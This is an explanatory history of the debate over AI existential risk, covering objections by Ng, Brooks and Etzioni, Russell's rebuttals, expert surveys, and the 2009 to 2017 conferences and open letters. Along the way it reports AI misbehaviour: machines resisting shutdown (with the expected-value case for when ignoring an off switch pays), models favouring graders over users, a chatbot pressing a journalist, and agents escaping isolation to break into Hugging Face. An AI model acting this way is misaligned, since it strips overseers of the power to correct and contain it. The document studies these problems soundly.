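Many AI researchers thought the warnings from Hawking, Musk and Bostrom, none of whom built AI systems, were premature. Khatchadourian observed in 2015 that those who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI. Most of their objections were practical ones, such as that human-level AI was too far off to study usefully and that existing systems were narrow tools. Some also feared that alarm would damage the field. Stuart Russell, who had written the 2014 article with Hawking, was the most prominent AI researcher to answer these objections.

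### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of Baidu. In a February 2015 interview published by Splinter as *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars one day and die of pollution there, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016 and was more concerned about robots taking people's jobs.

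Ng also had a technical reason. Developers had trained translation programs on nearly all the text that existed in both English and Chinese, yet the programs translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that people learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". His evidence showed that the programs learned less from each sentence, but not that they would always be worse than people, however much text they were trained on. Today's models still need vastly more text than a child hears, but they translate well because developers built much larger networks and trained them on far more text, most of it not translations. Ng was partly right about algorithms, since developers also needed new network designs.

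Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early" because AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, agreed that the field would one day have to face the philosophical problems Bostrom raised. He had explored them in a brief paper decades earlier and concluded that they were too remote to think about productively. He said that nobody responsible expected "anything remotely like A.I." in the next five to ten years, though most computer scientists saw no reason why it shouldn't happen in a million years. The dispute was therefore about the rate of progress, and he wanted evidence.

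Russell answered that the right time to start depends on how long the work will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. He made this argument in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (Russell, 2019), an article based on a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on it. If superintelligence is 50 years away and the control problem takes 40 years to solve, people have ten years to start. In the book, he also returned to the alien message of the 2014 article. According to TIME, humanity sends an automatic out-of-office reply in the new version.

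Some people who worried about advanced AI expected it to arrive later than their critics did. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) says that both its authors had later dates in mind than AI scientists tended to give. They wanted research to begin because they thought it would take several decades.

The asteroid analogy is a weaker reply to Ng's other claim, that nobody knew how to work on the problem. Astronomers would know the asteroid's path and the physics of deflecting it, but in 2015 nobody knew what kind of machine they would have to control. Some early theoretical work was about machines with explicitly written goals and fits today's models poorly. But at least some productive work was possible at the time. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed, partly as a contribution to safety, that they could train a system on people's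 judgements of which behaviour was better, and developers later trained chatbots in a similar way.

Russell also objected to the Mars comparison. Nobody was about to send billions of people there, whereas companies were already putting huge resources into making AI more capable. He thought a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

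### Brooks and the vacuum cleaner

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued from the limits of machines at the time. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), he wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

Brooks thought the Roomba perhaps had more intention than any other robot in the world. It comes out on schedule, slows near furniture and avoids falling down stairs. When its sensors detect dirt rattling in the airflow, it circles the spot until the rattling stops. But it does not distinguish people from other obstacles, as even a sheep does, and it does not know that houses exist. Deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress, could tell whether a picture contained a cat, but Brooks argued that it gave a machine no goals and no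 grasp of how cats differ from dogs.

Brooks did not expect faster computers alone to produce a malevolent AI. People had flown winged aircraft for more than a century before researchers got one to land on a branch like a bird, which took working out the mathematics of stalling as well as more computing power. A malevolent AI would need to understand the world and people, and would need hands or tools good enough to outdo theirs. Brooks thought each of these was much harder than landing on a branch. He expected AI to have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years if people were "spectacularly lucky".

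Good had also used a lizard as his example in 1962, but he thought reaching the lizard's level was the hard part. If he was right, the lizard-level AI that Brooks described would be a reason to start worrying.

Brooks also cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. The experts' predictions looked no different from anybody else's, and the predictions strongly tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that people were just guessing. This is a fair criticism of anyone who names a date, including anyone who says "a few hundred years". If experts are only guessing, they cannot rule out that human-level AI will come early.

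In a later video quoted by The Robot Report, Brooks called existing AI systems "all very narrow tools". *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes a related point from Etzioni, that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". A chess program can play superbly without ever deciding to do something else. The distinction between intelligence and autonomy is sound, but it offers little protection, because customers will pay more for a system that carries out a whole job than for one that waits for each instruction. By 2026 OpenAI was testing large groups of agents that worked without step-by-step supervision, including those that broke into Hugging Face.

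### The fear of another winter

AI had suffered several "winters", periods when funding dried up because results had fallen short of expectations. Lanier argued that the mythology of AI caused these disappointments, which ruined careers and start-ups. The computer scientist Toby Walsh also warned of another winter. His paper *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) called for more effort to manage public expectations, because machines still struggled with handling objects, common sense and understanding language.

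Other researchers worried more that people would fear AI than that they would be disappointed by it. Brooks called concern about evil AI "pure fear mongering". Etzioni compared such concern to weavers throwing their shoes into mechanical looms, and complained that predictions of doom left out benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents.

Russell suspected the researchers of tribalism, an instinct to defend AI against anything that sounded like an attack. His example was a 2016 report by a group of AI researchers, which said that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". He compared the group to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The report's wording does not quite support that comparison, since someone could doubt a "race" of robots and still think superhuman AI possible. But Russell had reason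 to complain that the report gave no argument for its claim.

The feared AI winter did not come, and investment in AI grew enormously in the decade after Musk's tweet, even as the warnings continued. Fear could still lead to restrictions on the field, but whether that is a good objection to the warnings depends on whether the danger is real.

### Eighty fellows and one question

Etzioni wanted data, so in March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it had honoured for sustained contributions to the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the full wording. The survey contained Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers wisdom and social skills as well as science, followed by the question "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

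Eighty fellows, or 41 per cent, replied. None chose the next 10 years. Six (7.5 per cent) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5 per cent) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25 per cent) chose never. According to Walsh, those who replied included Feigenbaum, Brooks and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning.

When Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, he combined the last two groups. He described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. BioEdge repeated the 92 per cent figure and quoted some of the fellows' comments, including "Centuries most likely. But not never." Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, wrote that many would have answered "several centuries" if the survey had offered it. Without that option, someone who expected superintelligence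 in 2045 gave the same answer as someone who expected it in 2500.

Russell had taken part in the poll and had answered "more than 25 years". He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that the poll had not asked about a threat. A respondent could expect advanced AI to arrive late and still think it dangerous. By Etzioni's reasoning, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also noted that Bostrom himself thought the experts he surveyed had given too little weight to late dates.

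Dafoe and Russell were plainly right on the main point. The poll measured when the fellows expected superintelligence, but Etzioni reported it as evidence of whether they feared it. Dafoe and Russell were less careful with their own figures. They suggested that the headline could have been that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligent AI "inevitable", although the fellows had said only that they expected it. They also cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied saw a substantial chance of a bad outcome, but only 29 had replied.

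Etzioni's answer, printed below theirs, was conciliatory. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that his poll had added needed data to the debate. He had also told Carmichael that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a timescale of 50 to 100 years or more, which is much closer to Bostrom's position than the dispute suggested.

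Walsh thought the poll's question was ambiguous and its answer options too coarse. In early 2017 he ran a larger survey with a different milestone, which Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had used in their own survey. He asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a computer that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | 10 per cent chance by | 50 per cent chance by | 90 per cent chance by |
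|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–13 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| 200 AI researchers, 2017 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| 101 robotics researchers, 2017 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of The Conversation, 2017 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

All the dates are medians. The 2017 researchers' date for an even chance was more than 20 years later than the one Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave. Walsh had expected a difference like this because 72 of the 170 people in the earlier survey had attended a conference on building general intelligence and might have been inclined to expect it soon.

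Walsh took his results as a sign that society might have more time to prepare than the public feared. That is a reasonable reading of the 50 per cent column, but the 10 per cent column is less comforting, since even these more cautious researchers saw a one in ten chance of human-level AI within about 18 years.

### Moonshine

Russell's favourite story about expert opinion comes from the history of the atomic bomb. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's most eminent nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine".

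Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. According to The New York Review of Books, he objected that even Rutherford could not know what somebody else might invent. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled thinking about it as he walked and stopped for a red light at Southampton Row. As he crossed, it occurred to him that if an element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction.

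The idea avoided the difficulty Rutherford had in mind. Physicists were then splitting atoms with beams of protons. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged, so they repel each other and most protons miss. The beam therefore uses far more energy than it releases. A neutron has no charge, and a chain reaction supplies its own neutrons. If their number doubles at each step, a single neutron leads to about 10²⁴ after 80 doublings, which is enough to split every atom in half a kilogram of uranium and takes about a millionth of a second in a bomb.

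Russell used the story against Brooks in 2014, writing that a discovery may prove an expert's "impossible" wrong within hours rather than centuries. A year later he told Khatchadourian that AI still needed breakthroughs, but that these "can happen overnight".

Szilard was right about the idea, but the weapon took much longer. The idea came to him about a day after the dismissal, though he gave no exact date. He did not know which element would work, and he first suspected beryllium because physicists had published a wrong figure for the mass of helium. Few of his colleagues were interested, and Patrick Blackett, later a Nobel laureate, told him that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. Chemists in Berlin discovered the splitting of uranium at the end of 1938, five years after the dismissal, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945, nearly twelve years after it.

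Enrico Fermi had also been doubtful. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that when Isidor Rabi asked him about a chain reaction, Fermi replied "Nuts!" and explained that he meant it was a remote possibility. Rabi asked how remote, and Fermi said 10 per cent, which Rabi did not consider remote. This story may be more useful than Rutherford's because Fermi's estimate was sensible. The mistake was to treat a one-in-ten chance of an atomic bomb as a reason to stop thinking about it. Anyone who heard in 2015 that AI was "eons away" could have asked for a number, as Rabi did.

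Rutherford knew as much as anybody about the methods of 1933, and he was right about them, since proton beams of that kind never became a source of power. He could not know about a method nobody had thought of. Brooks and Ng were also right about the systems of their day. An expert's dismissal is strong evidence about what present methods can do, but much weaker evidence about what future methods will do.

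But nobody can estimate from this story how often experts are wrong, because Russell chose a case where the expert was famously wrong. Experts have also dismissed perpetual motion machines, which remain impossible. Szilard himself told a friend in 1932 that only atomic energy could take people out of the solar system, which it has not done. Suppose that experts dismiss 100 ideas and three eventually work. People may retell the stories of those three, but the experts will still have been right 97 per cent of the time. A 3 per cent chance may justify some preparation if the invention could destroy cities, but it does not justify believing that the invention will work. Russell made no stronger claim, and accepted in 2014 that the story did not prove AI would end the world.

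Brooks treated the long history of murderous computers in films as a reason to take the fear of AI less seriously. Szilard's case suggests that a fear's origin in fiction is a poor guide to whether it is sound. He had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, which describes a war in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. Partly because of the novel, he knew what a chain reaction might lead to when he applied for a patent on it in 1934, so he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

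### The fault in fixed objectives

Most of the objections about timing do not affect Russell's main argument, which concerns how engineers build AI. In what he called the "standard model", people give a machine a fixed objective and it finds the best way to achieve that objective. This works well in a game, where the objective is to win, but outside games people cannot write down everything they care about, so the machine will sacrifice whatever they left out. Wiener had made this point in 1960. Russell's modern example was social media algorithms designed to maximise clicks, which he argued had learned to do so by changing what users wanted.

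Russell did not trust the off switch for the same reason. Like Bostrom, he expected a machine to resist being shut down simply because a shutdown would interfere with its objective. He thought people could no more "just switch it off" than they could beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, just by putting stones in the right places.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed that a machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences but be uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because its owner can use the switch to stop a bad plan. Suppose a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If the machine goes ahead, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner stops the plan only when it is bad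 and always does so then, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The advantage depends on the machine's uncertainty and the owner's judgement. If the owner decides wrongly one time in ten, the average falls from 6 to 5. If the owner is wrong more than four times in ten, the machine does better by ignoring the switch. It also does better by ignoring a fallible owner once it is certain its plan is good. Russell's proposal therefore needs a machine that stays uncertain as long as it could be wrong, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that in a very capable system.

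Russell's criticism, like some of Bostrom's examples, fits today's leading models less well, because nobody writes a goal into the finished system. But training does have a kind of fixed objective, which is a high score from the grader. In the o3 experiment, later versions favored the grader over their users, which is an example of the trouble Russell expected.

Russell saw another way for models to acquire goals. In 2023 he told Radio Davos, a World Economic Forum podcast, that a system trained to imitate human writing might pick up the goals behind it, since people often write to persuade somebody or win office. He cited Microsoft's chatbot, which had kept urging a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife even after the journalist tried to change the subject. Russell considered a hidden goal the natural explanation but allowed that there could be others. If he was right, removing fixed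 objectives would not be enough, because models could still acquire goals that nobody had chosen.

### What nuclear engineers do

Russell often compared AI with nuclear power, and less often with nuclear weapons. He wrote that calling people Luddites for pointing out the risks of AI was like calling nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting to control the fission reaction. Nuclear engineers treat containment as part of designing a reactor, and he wanted AI researchers to treat control the same way. On Radio Davos, he said that building human-level AI without solving the control problem would be like generating electricity from "uncontained explosions" because nobody could work out how to keep the reaction inside a reactor.

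Russell also used the nuclear comparison against Pinker. Pinker had argued that an advanced society's culture of safety would deal with the serious risks of AI, so there was no need to call attention to them. Russell replied that a culture of safety consists of people calling attention to risks, and that Chernobyl and Fukushima had still happened in advanced societies.

Russell argued that safety also protects AI's benefits. In the two decades after 1990, the world added new nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate it had reached just before Chernobyl, and he blamed nuclear accidents for the slowdown. But Italy gave up nuclear power in 1990 without having had such an accident, so Brooks and Etzioni could cite the same history as an example of fear holding back a useful technology. Both explanations are probably true, since the accidents caused the fear. Either way, a disaster at one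 AI company could make the public lose trust in all of them.

The main weakness of the comparison is that nuclear engineers know more about their machines than AI developers do. They can calculate how much heat a reactor produces and how much pressure its containment must withstand, and they have learned from earlier accidents. AI developers have no equivalent figures for a machine more capable than its makers. This makes Russell's demand harder to satisfy, but it is hardly a reason to drop it. In February, Bove (2026) reported that Russell was still warning that large technology companies were recklessly gambling with the future of the human species.

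### How the forecasts look in late 2026

Researchers now have a rough measure of how far AI has moved beyond narrow tools. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, reports the "time horizon" of leading models, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and METR estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

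Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, but the tasks are mostly in software, and an employee who failed half of them would soon lose the job. Many jobs also consist of work that is hard to check. A long time horizon is good evidence against Brooks's picture of tools that each solve one small problem, but it does not show that human-level AI has arrived.

The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked about something closer to that. Its milestone is AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting) said 2047. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's latest results. These dates are earlier than the 2061 and 2065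 of Walsh's researchers, even though the standard for office work is much higher. But Walsh's milestone included physical jobs, and his respondents could answer "never", so the gap does not precisely measure how much experts have changed their minds.

Some predictions have clearly failed. The ten years that Etzioni expected to pass without "anything remotely like A.I." ended in 2025, almost three years after the release of ChatGPT. He also offered a $50,000 prize for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of a New York science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds, and no entrant scored above 60 per cent. In 2019 his own institute announced a program that answered more than 90 per cent of such questions correctly, excluding those with diagrams. Feigenbaum's prediction of "eons" is very hard to defend when experts give a median date only 24 years away. Brooks wrote in 2014 that no one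 was really trying to connect a broad understanding of the world to a robot, but engineers now use language models to direct robots. Russell did better when he told the Carnegie Council (2020) in February 2020 that AI would figure out language in the 2020s.

Brooks's comparison with a lizard is harder to judge because it was about intention, and people still disagree about whether a model intends anything, even one that can do three days of a programmer's work. His emphasis on hands has held up better than the rest of his case, because machines have progressed faster at office work than at handling objects.

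Superintelligence, meaning a machine much smarter than the best people in practically every field, including social skills, had not arrived by March 2026, so any of the 80 AAAI fellows could still be right. The six who chose 10 to 25 years would be right if it arrived by 2041, and the 54 who chose more than 25 years would be right if it arrived around 2050. Etzioni misread the poll, but that does not make the fellows' answers bad forecasts.

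It is also too early to confirm Ng's forecast of "hundreds of years" before AI turns evil. His reason for it is weaker now. He saw no realistic path from the work of 2015 to dangerous machines, but today's most capable systems descend directly from that work. Russell's central prediction, that a superintelligence with a fixed and faulty objective would be catastrophic, is untested because no such machine exists.

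Nobody can yet say how much warning people will get. In 2020 Etzioni argued that clear signs of progress, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine, would appear before human-level AI and leave ample time to design off switches. Several such signs have since appeared. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in a year, and people may have much less time between the first clear warning and human-level AI than he expected.

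## Scientific meetings, open letters and government responses, 2009 to 2017

### The 2009 panel

The AAAI, the main professional body for AI researchers, looked into the warnings five years before *Superintelligence* appeared. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. Until then the association had paid almost no attention to AI's effects on society. Horvitz, who had known Good, told The New Yorker that it would be useful to find out whether researchers could prepare for a poor outcome, even if they thought such scenarios "crazy or low-probability".

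AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, including Horvitz, his co-chair Bart Selman of Cornell University, Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni. Bostrom, Joy and Vinge, who had warned about advanced AI, were not members. The panel had three groups, covering short-term problems, law and ethics, and "pace, concerns, control". It met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California where biologists had discussed the hazards of genetic engineering in 1975. The biologists had met during a moratorium on some of their research, whereas AI researchers faced no such emergency and often called their field's progress disappointing.

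In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that panel members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions wanted researchers to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explain why scientists felt comfortable about them, but the report doesn't give that explanation. It does recommend research on how to check the behaviour of complex systems. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

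David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago chaired that group and disagreed with its reassuring tone. He told The New Yorker that he was uncomfortable saying people were 99 per cent certain to be safe for fifty years, which felt "like hubris". Nobody on the panel published a probability, so it is hard to tell how far apart they were. Someone who put the risk at 3 per cent could have agreed with both McAllester and the report's phrase "low likelihood".

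In *The Singularity* (2009), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported a conversation in which McAllester predicted two milestones. The first was that people would be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became genuinely helpful. The second, which would come later, was an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer repeatedly improves itself. McAllester thought the chain reaction could happen within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. Fortnow thought it would never happen, because he believed people reason in ways that computers never can. Chatbots have since reached the first milestone but not the second, although AI now does part of the work of improving AI.

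When someone asked McAllester about the report, he replied that he was trying his hardest to make the chain reaction happen.

The panel was more worried about crime. Its short-term group imagined malicious software that would learn about particular people and organisations over a long period and then secretly do them costly harm. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack, but they wanted researchers to work on defences before one occurred.

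Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the long-running Stanford project of that name to the panel's 2009 discussions. The project's list of subjects included the loss of control of AI systems, but its first report, in 2016, annoyed Russell by dismissing superhuman robots.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

By 2015 many researchers had changed their minds about how urgent the subject was. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a conference in Puerto Rico, Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had seen no need for immediate action, and that the warnings had come from outside the field and seemed alarmist. He now saw a change "among a good fraction of AI researchers", mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. Deep learning had made rapid progress at recognising images and speech in those years, while Good's argument and the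 objections to it had changed little.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others had started in 2014, held the conference from 2 to 5 January. About 80 people attended, according to *2015*, the institute's review of its year (Conn, 2015). The organising committee included the three founders of DeepMind as well as Horvitz, Selman and Russell (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). Tegmark told The New Yorker that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. The organisers admitted no reporters, and nobody could repeat a speaker's remarks without permission.

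People who had warned about superintelligence now shared a programme with people who built AI. One session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke, and the panellists included Vinge, Shane Legg of DeepMind and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of AI for years. At least five members of the 2009 panel also came to Puerto Rico.

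This was a real change from 2009, but the guests were not a fair sample of the field. The organisers chose them, and people who thought the subject silly had little reason to spend a weekend there. Neither Ng nor Rodney Brooks is among those named in the official photograph.

### A letter that Hawking and Etzioni could both sign

Nearly everyone at the conference signed an open letter, which the institute published a week later. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported just over 70 initial signatories, and thousands more followed. Hawking signed the letter, as did Etzioni, who thought talk of an AI apocalypse was harming his field's reputation. At least eight of the 2009 panel's 25 members also signed.

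They could all sign the letter because it committed them to very little. Its full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories agreed that AI was progressing steadily, that its effect on society would probably grow, and that its benefits could be huge, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty. They recommended research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not use the words "risk", "danger", "extinction" or "superintelligence", and the nearest it comes to a warning is a reference to "potential pitfalls".

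In the letter, "pitfall" could mean the end of the human race to Hawking and a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian to Etzioni. Tegmark had wanted this kind of common ground. The signatures show that by 2015 a researcher could support work on AI safety without embarrassment. They don't prove that thousands of experts feared extinction, and citing them as proof treats an answer to one question as an answer to another, a mistake Etzioni later made with his poll.

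### Verification, validity, security and control

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), a longer document that accompanied the letter, contained the specific proposals. Much of it concerns near-term issues such as jobs, privacy, autonomous weapons and legal liability. For example, if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might face 20,000 lawsuits rather than gratitude for the lives saved. The technical part divides safety research into four areas, each with a short-term and a long-term version.

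| Area | What researchers should find out | A long-term problem |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Whether they built the system right | How to prove anything about a system that keeps rewriting itself |
| Validity | Whether they built the right system | How to give a machine goals that still make sense in unfamiliar situations |
| Security | How to stop outsiders from manipulating it | How to confine a system that might itself be the attacker |
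| Control | Whether they can fix a system they built wrong | How to build a machine that does not resist being switched off or changed |

Verification means proving mathematically that if the environment satisfies the assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies the requirements ψ. Such a proof can be correct and still not protect anyone, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ is not what people wanted. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is required to clean up as much dirt as possible, when it should be required to keep the floor clean. If it can also empty its container, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up again and again.

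That second kind of failure is a problem of validity. No proof can rule it out, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against. Wiener's war-game machine has the same problem, since proving that it would maximise its score would not have made it safe.

Self-improving machines also make verification harder. A cautious machine would prove that its redesigned successor was safe before switching to it. To rely on the successor's own proofs, it would have to show that the successor's reasoning was sound. But the logician Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the machine cannot directly prove the soundness of a successor that reasons by the same rules. Russell and colleagues did not know whether there was a way around this.

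On control, they drew on instrumental convergence and wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which do not try to prevent people from shutting them down or giving them a different purpose. They also thought a very capable system trained by reward might try to take control of the reward signal.

Russell and colleagues wrote that the long-term half of the agenda was worth pursuing if there was a "non-negligible" chance of machines that surpass people at most mental tasks, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. The argument about probability is sound, but a smoke alarm would be a better comparison, because insurance pays out after a fire, whereas research on control is useful only if it works before the harm occurs.

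Russell and colleagues mentioned nuclear physics in the agenda only when citing Rutherford's "moonshine" remark as a reason not to trust confident denials. They did not compare the dangers of AI with those of nuclear weapons.

The research agenda's four areas have had uneven success. Nobody can prove much about how a large neural network will behave, so verification has contributed less to the safety of today's leading models than hoped. The long-term security problem has turned out to be a practical one. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were supposed to be isolated and were far from superintelligent.

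### "To protect mankind from machines"

Many news reports were far more alarming than the letter. CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) began with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though it described this as decades away. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers* (Griffin, 2015) had a calmer headline but a picture of out-of-control computers from the film *I, Robot*. A caption in The Star's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) said the signatories feared that unfettered AI might be "a real threat to humanity".

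Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused the journalists responsible of lying. It complained that neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted anyone who helped write the letter, and that both had relied on old remarks by Musk and Hawking. Selman told the magazine that the letter was partly meant to calm people down. He called superintelligence "one angle that you could worry about", but said it was not a big worry for him and his colleagues. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was alarmed that reporters had written about almost nothing else.

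Popular Science was right about the letter's text, but reporters had not invented the fear. Several signatories had expressed it in public, and the accompanying agenda covered the loss of control at length. The magazine soon had to add an update, after Musk announced a $10 million donation for safety research and spoke of scenarios in which human civilisation does not recover. It conceded that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

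Selman's reassurance also depended partly on a forecast. He doubted that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians, and thought the barriers might be fundamental. His doubt about mathematics has not held up well, since Claude has helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### What Musk's ten million dollars bought

Musk said the letter had persuaded him to give the money, because so many leading researchers agreed that safety was important. The Future of Life Institute invited proposals and received nearly 300. Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that the institute chose 37 teams on 1 July 2015 to share about $7 million. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, supplied $1.2 million of this, so the first round used a little under $6 million of Musk's money. The institute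 kept the remaining $4 million or so for whatever proved most promising.

Three projects, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford, studied how machines could learn people's preferences by watching them, the approach Russell later developed in *Human Compatible*. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied how to keep a superintelligence's interests in line with human values. Manuela Veloso, another member of the 2009 panel, worked on AI systems that explain their decisions. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, wanted systems that would recognize situations their designers had not foreseen and act cautiously in them.

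Other grants went to economics, law and policy. The Oxford Martin School, which included Bostrom's institute, reported in *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* (2015) that $136,000 went to a study of how to keep autonomous weapons under "meaningful human control", and $1.5 million to a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run together. In the same report, Tegmark complained that the *Terminator* films distracted people from the real issues.

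The best assessment of the programme is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Open Philanthropy had co-funded the programme and so had some interest in judging it a success, but the update was fairly critical. By then the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and the recipients had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy's programme officer thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and nine others were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. But some of the money had gone to people who would probably have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers describing their existing work as safety research to get a grant.

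Many of the projects had small budgets, averaging about $60,000 a year, which was less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost. In December 2015, five months after the awards, Musk and his co-founders announced $1 billion for OpenAI, a hundred times his donation for safety research. Although OpenAI's founders also promised to work on safety, the money to build advanced AI was growing much faster than the money to study how to control it.

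The programme probably had more influence through the people it involved. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was one of its reviewers. Open Philanthropy believed that four of the funded projects would not have passed the first round of selection without his support.

### The Asilomar principles, January 2017

The Future of Life Institute held its next large conference at Asilomar, in the same place as the 2009 panel. Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) called it a sequel to Puerto Rico. The participants drew up 23 principles for AI and kept only those that at least 90 per cent of them supported. Hawking and Musk were among those who endorsed the result. Most of the principles concern research, privacy, transparency and the sharing of benefits, but the last five are about the longer term:

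- Since experts do not agree on how capable AI could become, people should avoid strong assumptions about its upper limits.
- Advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, so people should plan for it with matching care and resources.
- People must plan for the risks of AI, especially catastrophic or existential ones, and reduce them in proportion to their expected impact.
- AI systems that can improve or copy themselves in a way that leads to rapid growth must be under strict safety and control measures.
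- Superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and benefit all humanity, not one state or organisation.

The 2009 panel wanted to reassure the public about an intelligence explosion, and the 2015 letter avoided the subject. In 2017, nine-tenths of the attendees at a conference that included many leading researchers agreed to principles that named existential risk and called for strict controls on self-improving machines. The last principle closely follows the norm Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence*.

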